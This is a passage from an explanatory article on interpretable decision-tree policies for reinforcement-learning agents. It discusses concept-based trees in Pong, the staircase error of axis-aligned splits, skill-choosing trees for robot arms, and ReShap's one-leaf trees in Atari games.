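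In Pong, the tree revealed a previously unknown flaw. The unguided agent positioned its paddle mainly by the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This works because the opponent is programmed to follow the ball with a small delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are more than 99% correlated. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible, both the concept agents and the pixel networks fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps hadn't revealed this flaw because they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

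The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. The new agent could play both versions of the game. The Pong result is stronger evidence for readable policies than the wall-follower in DistShift, because nobody had designed Pong to expose the problem.

The extractor was close to ideal in these experiments because it read the objects from the game's memory instead of recognising them on the screen. Delfosse and colleagues also simulated a worse extractor, which missed 5% of the objects and shifted positions by a few pixels, and performance dropped noticeably only in Kangaroo. But the agents in this test used a neural network instead of a tree. A tree may react more abruptly, because a small error in position can send a state down a different branch.

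Someone also has to think of the right concepts. For example, object positions don't describe the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, a problem Delfosse and colleagues leave to future work. The dissertation *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) says that researchers rarely test with people whether concept bottlenecks are as interpretable as claimed.

### A staircase or a slanted test

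When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees got worse in six of nine games, while the neural networks got significantly worse in only one. A tree with axis-aligned splits can only approximate the difference between two heights, which a network can compute internally.

Suppose a ball's height b and a paddle's height p each range from 0 to 1, with all combinations equally likely, and the paddle should move up whenever b is greater than p. On a plot of b against p, the boundary between "up" and "down" is the diagonal of a square. Each leaf of an axis-aligned tree covers a rectangle and assigns one action to all of it. If the diagonal crosses a rectangle over a width w, the rectangle contains a square of side w that the diagonal cuts in half. The leaf's action is wrong in one of these halves, an area of w²/2.

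With L leaves, the tree does best when each covers an equal share of the diagonal, so that w = 1/L. The boundary then looks like a staircase, and the tree is wrong in

L × 1/(2L²) = 1/(2L)

of the states. With 16 leaves that is about 3.1%, and an error below 1% takes more than 50 leaves. The oblique test "b − p > 0" makes no errors with two leaves. In Pong the staircase might cost little reward, because all its mistakes occur when the ball and paddle are nearly level, but the larger tree is still harder to read.

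This oblique test is easy to read because it means "the ball is above the paddle". A trained test is more likely to look like "0.4 × height − 1.3 × speed + 0.8 × tilt > 0.2". The reader has to do arithmetic on quantities with different units, and no single feature determines the result. With eight features, as in LunarLander, each test contains eight weights and a threshold, so a 16-leaf tree has 135 numbers in its tests instead of 15. The distance relation in Pong is also an oblique test, but people chose its weights in advance to make it meaningful. Delfosse and colleagues cite *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* as evidence that such distances let compact trees play well.

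Saulières describes several richer kinds of tree. One oblique tree has 1.1% as many parameters as the network it copies, though for a network with 100,000 parameters that would still be 1,100 numbers. Non-linear trees test curved functions of the features. An evolutionary algorithm finds these functions, and the designer then prunes the tree and optimises it again. A soft tree for a Mario game gives every pixel a weight and displays each test as a heatmap, so a reader can see which parts of the screen matter. However, the tree came close to the network's performance only as it grew deeper.

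Ensembles such as the Extra-Trees of Ernst and colleagues combine many trees, so no single readable path leads to a decision. Saulières reports that random forests, which average trees grown on different samples of the data, drove better than single trees in a racing simulator but were less interpretable.

An ensemble can still help researchers test an explanation. Sieusahai and Guzdial used a boosted ensemble of 100 trees to find the sprites that seemed most important, then altered them and checked whether the original network changed its action. The network changed its action in 72% of cases on average, ranging from 41% in Asterix to 95% in Ms. Pac-Man. They don't report how often altering randomly chosen sprites would change the action, so this is only moderate evidence that the trees and the network rely on the same objects.

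### Leaves that choose skills

Robot arms pose a different problem, because they need a continuous command for several joints at every step. In *SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025), each leaf chooses a skill, a learned pattern of movement that lasts ten steps. A neural network first learns 8 or 16 skills from recorded demonstrations. The tree then uses the positions of the arm and the objects to pick a skill, and the network turns it into joint commands. The tree makes only 28 decisions in an episode of 280 steps.

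Wen and colleagues trained a soft tree by reinforcement learning, then copied it into a crisp tree with CART, using only its more successful episodes as examples. For comparison, they copied a neural agent with continuous skills in the same way. The table shows the average number of subtasks completed.

| Task | Tree choosing discrete skills (64 leaves) | Tree copying the neural agent | Leaves of that tree | Neural agent |
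|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, first set | 3.25 | 1.32 | 970 | 3.08 |
| Kitchen, second set | 2.62 | 1.20 | 985 | 2.82 |
| CALVIN, a desk with a drawer and lights | 3.00 | 1.49 | 1,006 | 2.80 |
| Office cleaning | 2.00 | 0.00 | 961 | 1.48 |

The skill trees performed about as well as the neural agent, and most of the differences between them were small compared with the variation between episodes. The skill trees did much better than the other trees despite having about a fifteenth as many leaves. A skill tree with only three levels of tests completed an average of 3.03 of the four subtasks in the first kitchen task.

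This success depends on leaving the difficult control to the network. To find out what each skill does, Wen and colleagues ran one skill at a time and recorded which subtasks the arm completed. A reader can then learn that the agent chose a skill suited to moving the kettle, but not why the arm followed a particular path or dropped the kettle. The method also needs demonstrations, and the researchers say it isn't well suited to images.

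### ReShap and the one-leaf trees

In *ReShap*, Qian and colleagues tested trees that play from images. A neural network reduces each set of four frames to 16 numbers, which no person chose or named. They then fit a decision tree, a logistic regression and a linear regression to the teacher's actions over 1,000 episodes. The linear regression predicts the action's number and rounds it. LunarLander serves as a comparison because its eight features are physical quantities and don't need to be extracted from images. The table shows each model's return as a share of its teacher's.

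| Game and teacher | Possible actions | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | 9 | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | 9 | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 18 | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 18 | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 4 | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |

The trees kept nearly all of the return in both Atari games, even with 18 actions. Linear regression failed because the action numbers have no meaningful order. If action 4 or action 12 could be right in a state, the model may predict action 8, which can be an unrelated move.

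However, these results don't show that a readable tree can play the games. Qian and colleagues print only the first three levels of each tree to keep it legible, but the returns come from the full trees. A tree with three levels of tests has at most eight leaves, so it couldn't use all 18 Road Runner actions. The network also still interprets the images, and the tree replaces only the final step from the 16 numbers to an action.

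With teachers trained by A2C, an actor-critic method, both Atari trees shrank to a single leaf. The Ms. Pac-Man teacher took action 8 ("down and left" in the standard Atari numbering) in all 173,506 recorded states, and the Road Runner teacher took action 4 ("left") in all 278,159. The Road Runner normally runs left, so always pressing left isn't an absurd strategy.

A tree with a single leaf shows that the agent chose the same action in every recorded state, whatever was on the screen. This is useful to know before looking for a subtle strategy, although counting the actions would show it too. The tree doesn't show why training produced this behaviour, whether another action would have earned more, or how the agent would act on screens it never reached. Even in the recorded states, the network may have scored the actions differently from image to image while always ranking the same one highest.

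These trees show only that the agent's behaviour was simple. The one-node trees that Kinská and colleagues found were guaranteed to perform near-optimally, so they showed that the problem itself was simple.

### Actions or values in larger trees

None of these experiments compares action leaves with value leaves on the same large task. The trees that played Atari games or controlled robot arms well had actions or skills in their leaves. RAMi's value trees were compact and accurate, but Liu and colleagues didn't measure how well they would play. Trees with action leaves therefore have the better record on large tasks, partly because the value trees weren't tested in the same way.

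Value leaves also become harder to read as the number of actions grows. With 18 actions, a 64-leaf value tree for Road Runner would contain 1,152 values. RAMi avoids long lists by letting the tree test the action as well as the objects, but a reader who wants to compare actions then has to follow a separate path for each one.

A value tree can waste more tests when there are more features. For example, it may test the number of lives left, which can change every action's expected return without changing which action is best. Predicting advantages, as RAMi does, removes most of this problem, though the tree may still test for differences in advantage that don't change the best action.

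Skills could make value leaves practical again for robot arms, because a leaf can list a value for each of 16 skills. A reader could then see whether the second-best skill was nearly as good as the best, though both values would depend on how well the neural network carried out those skills.
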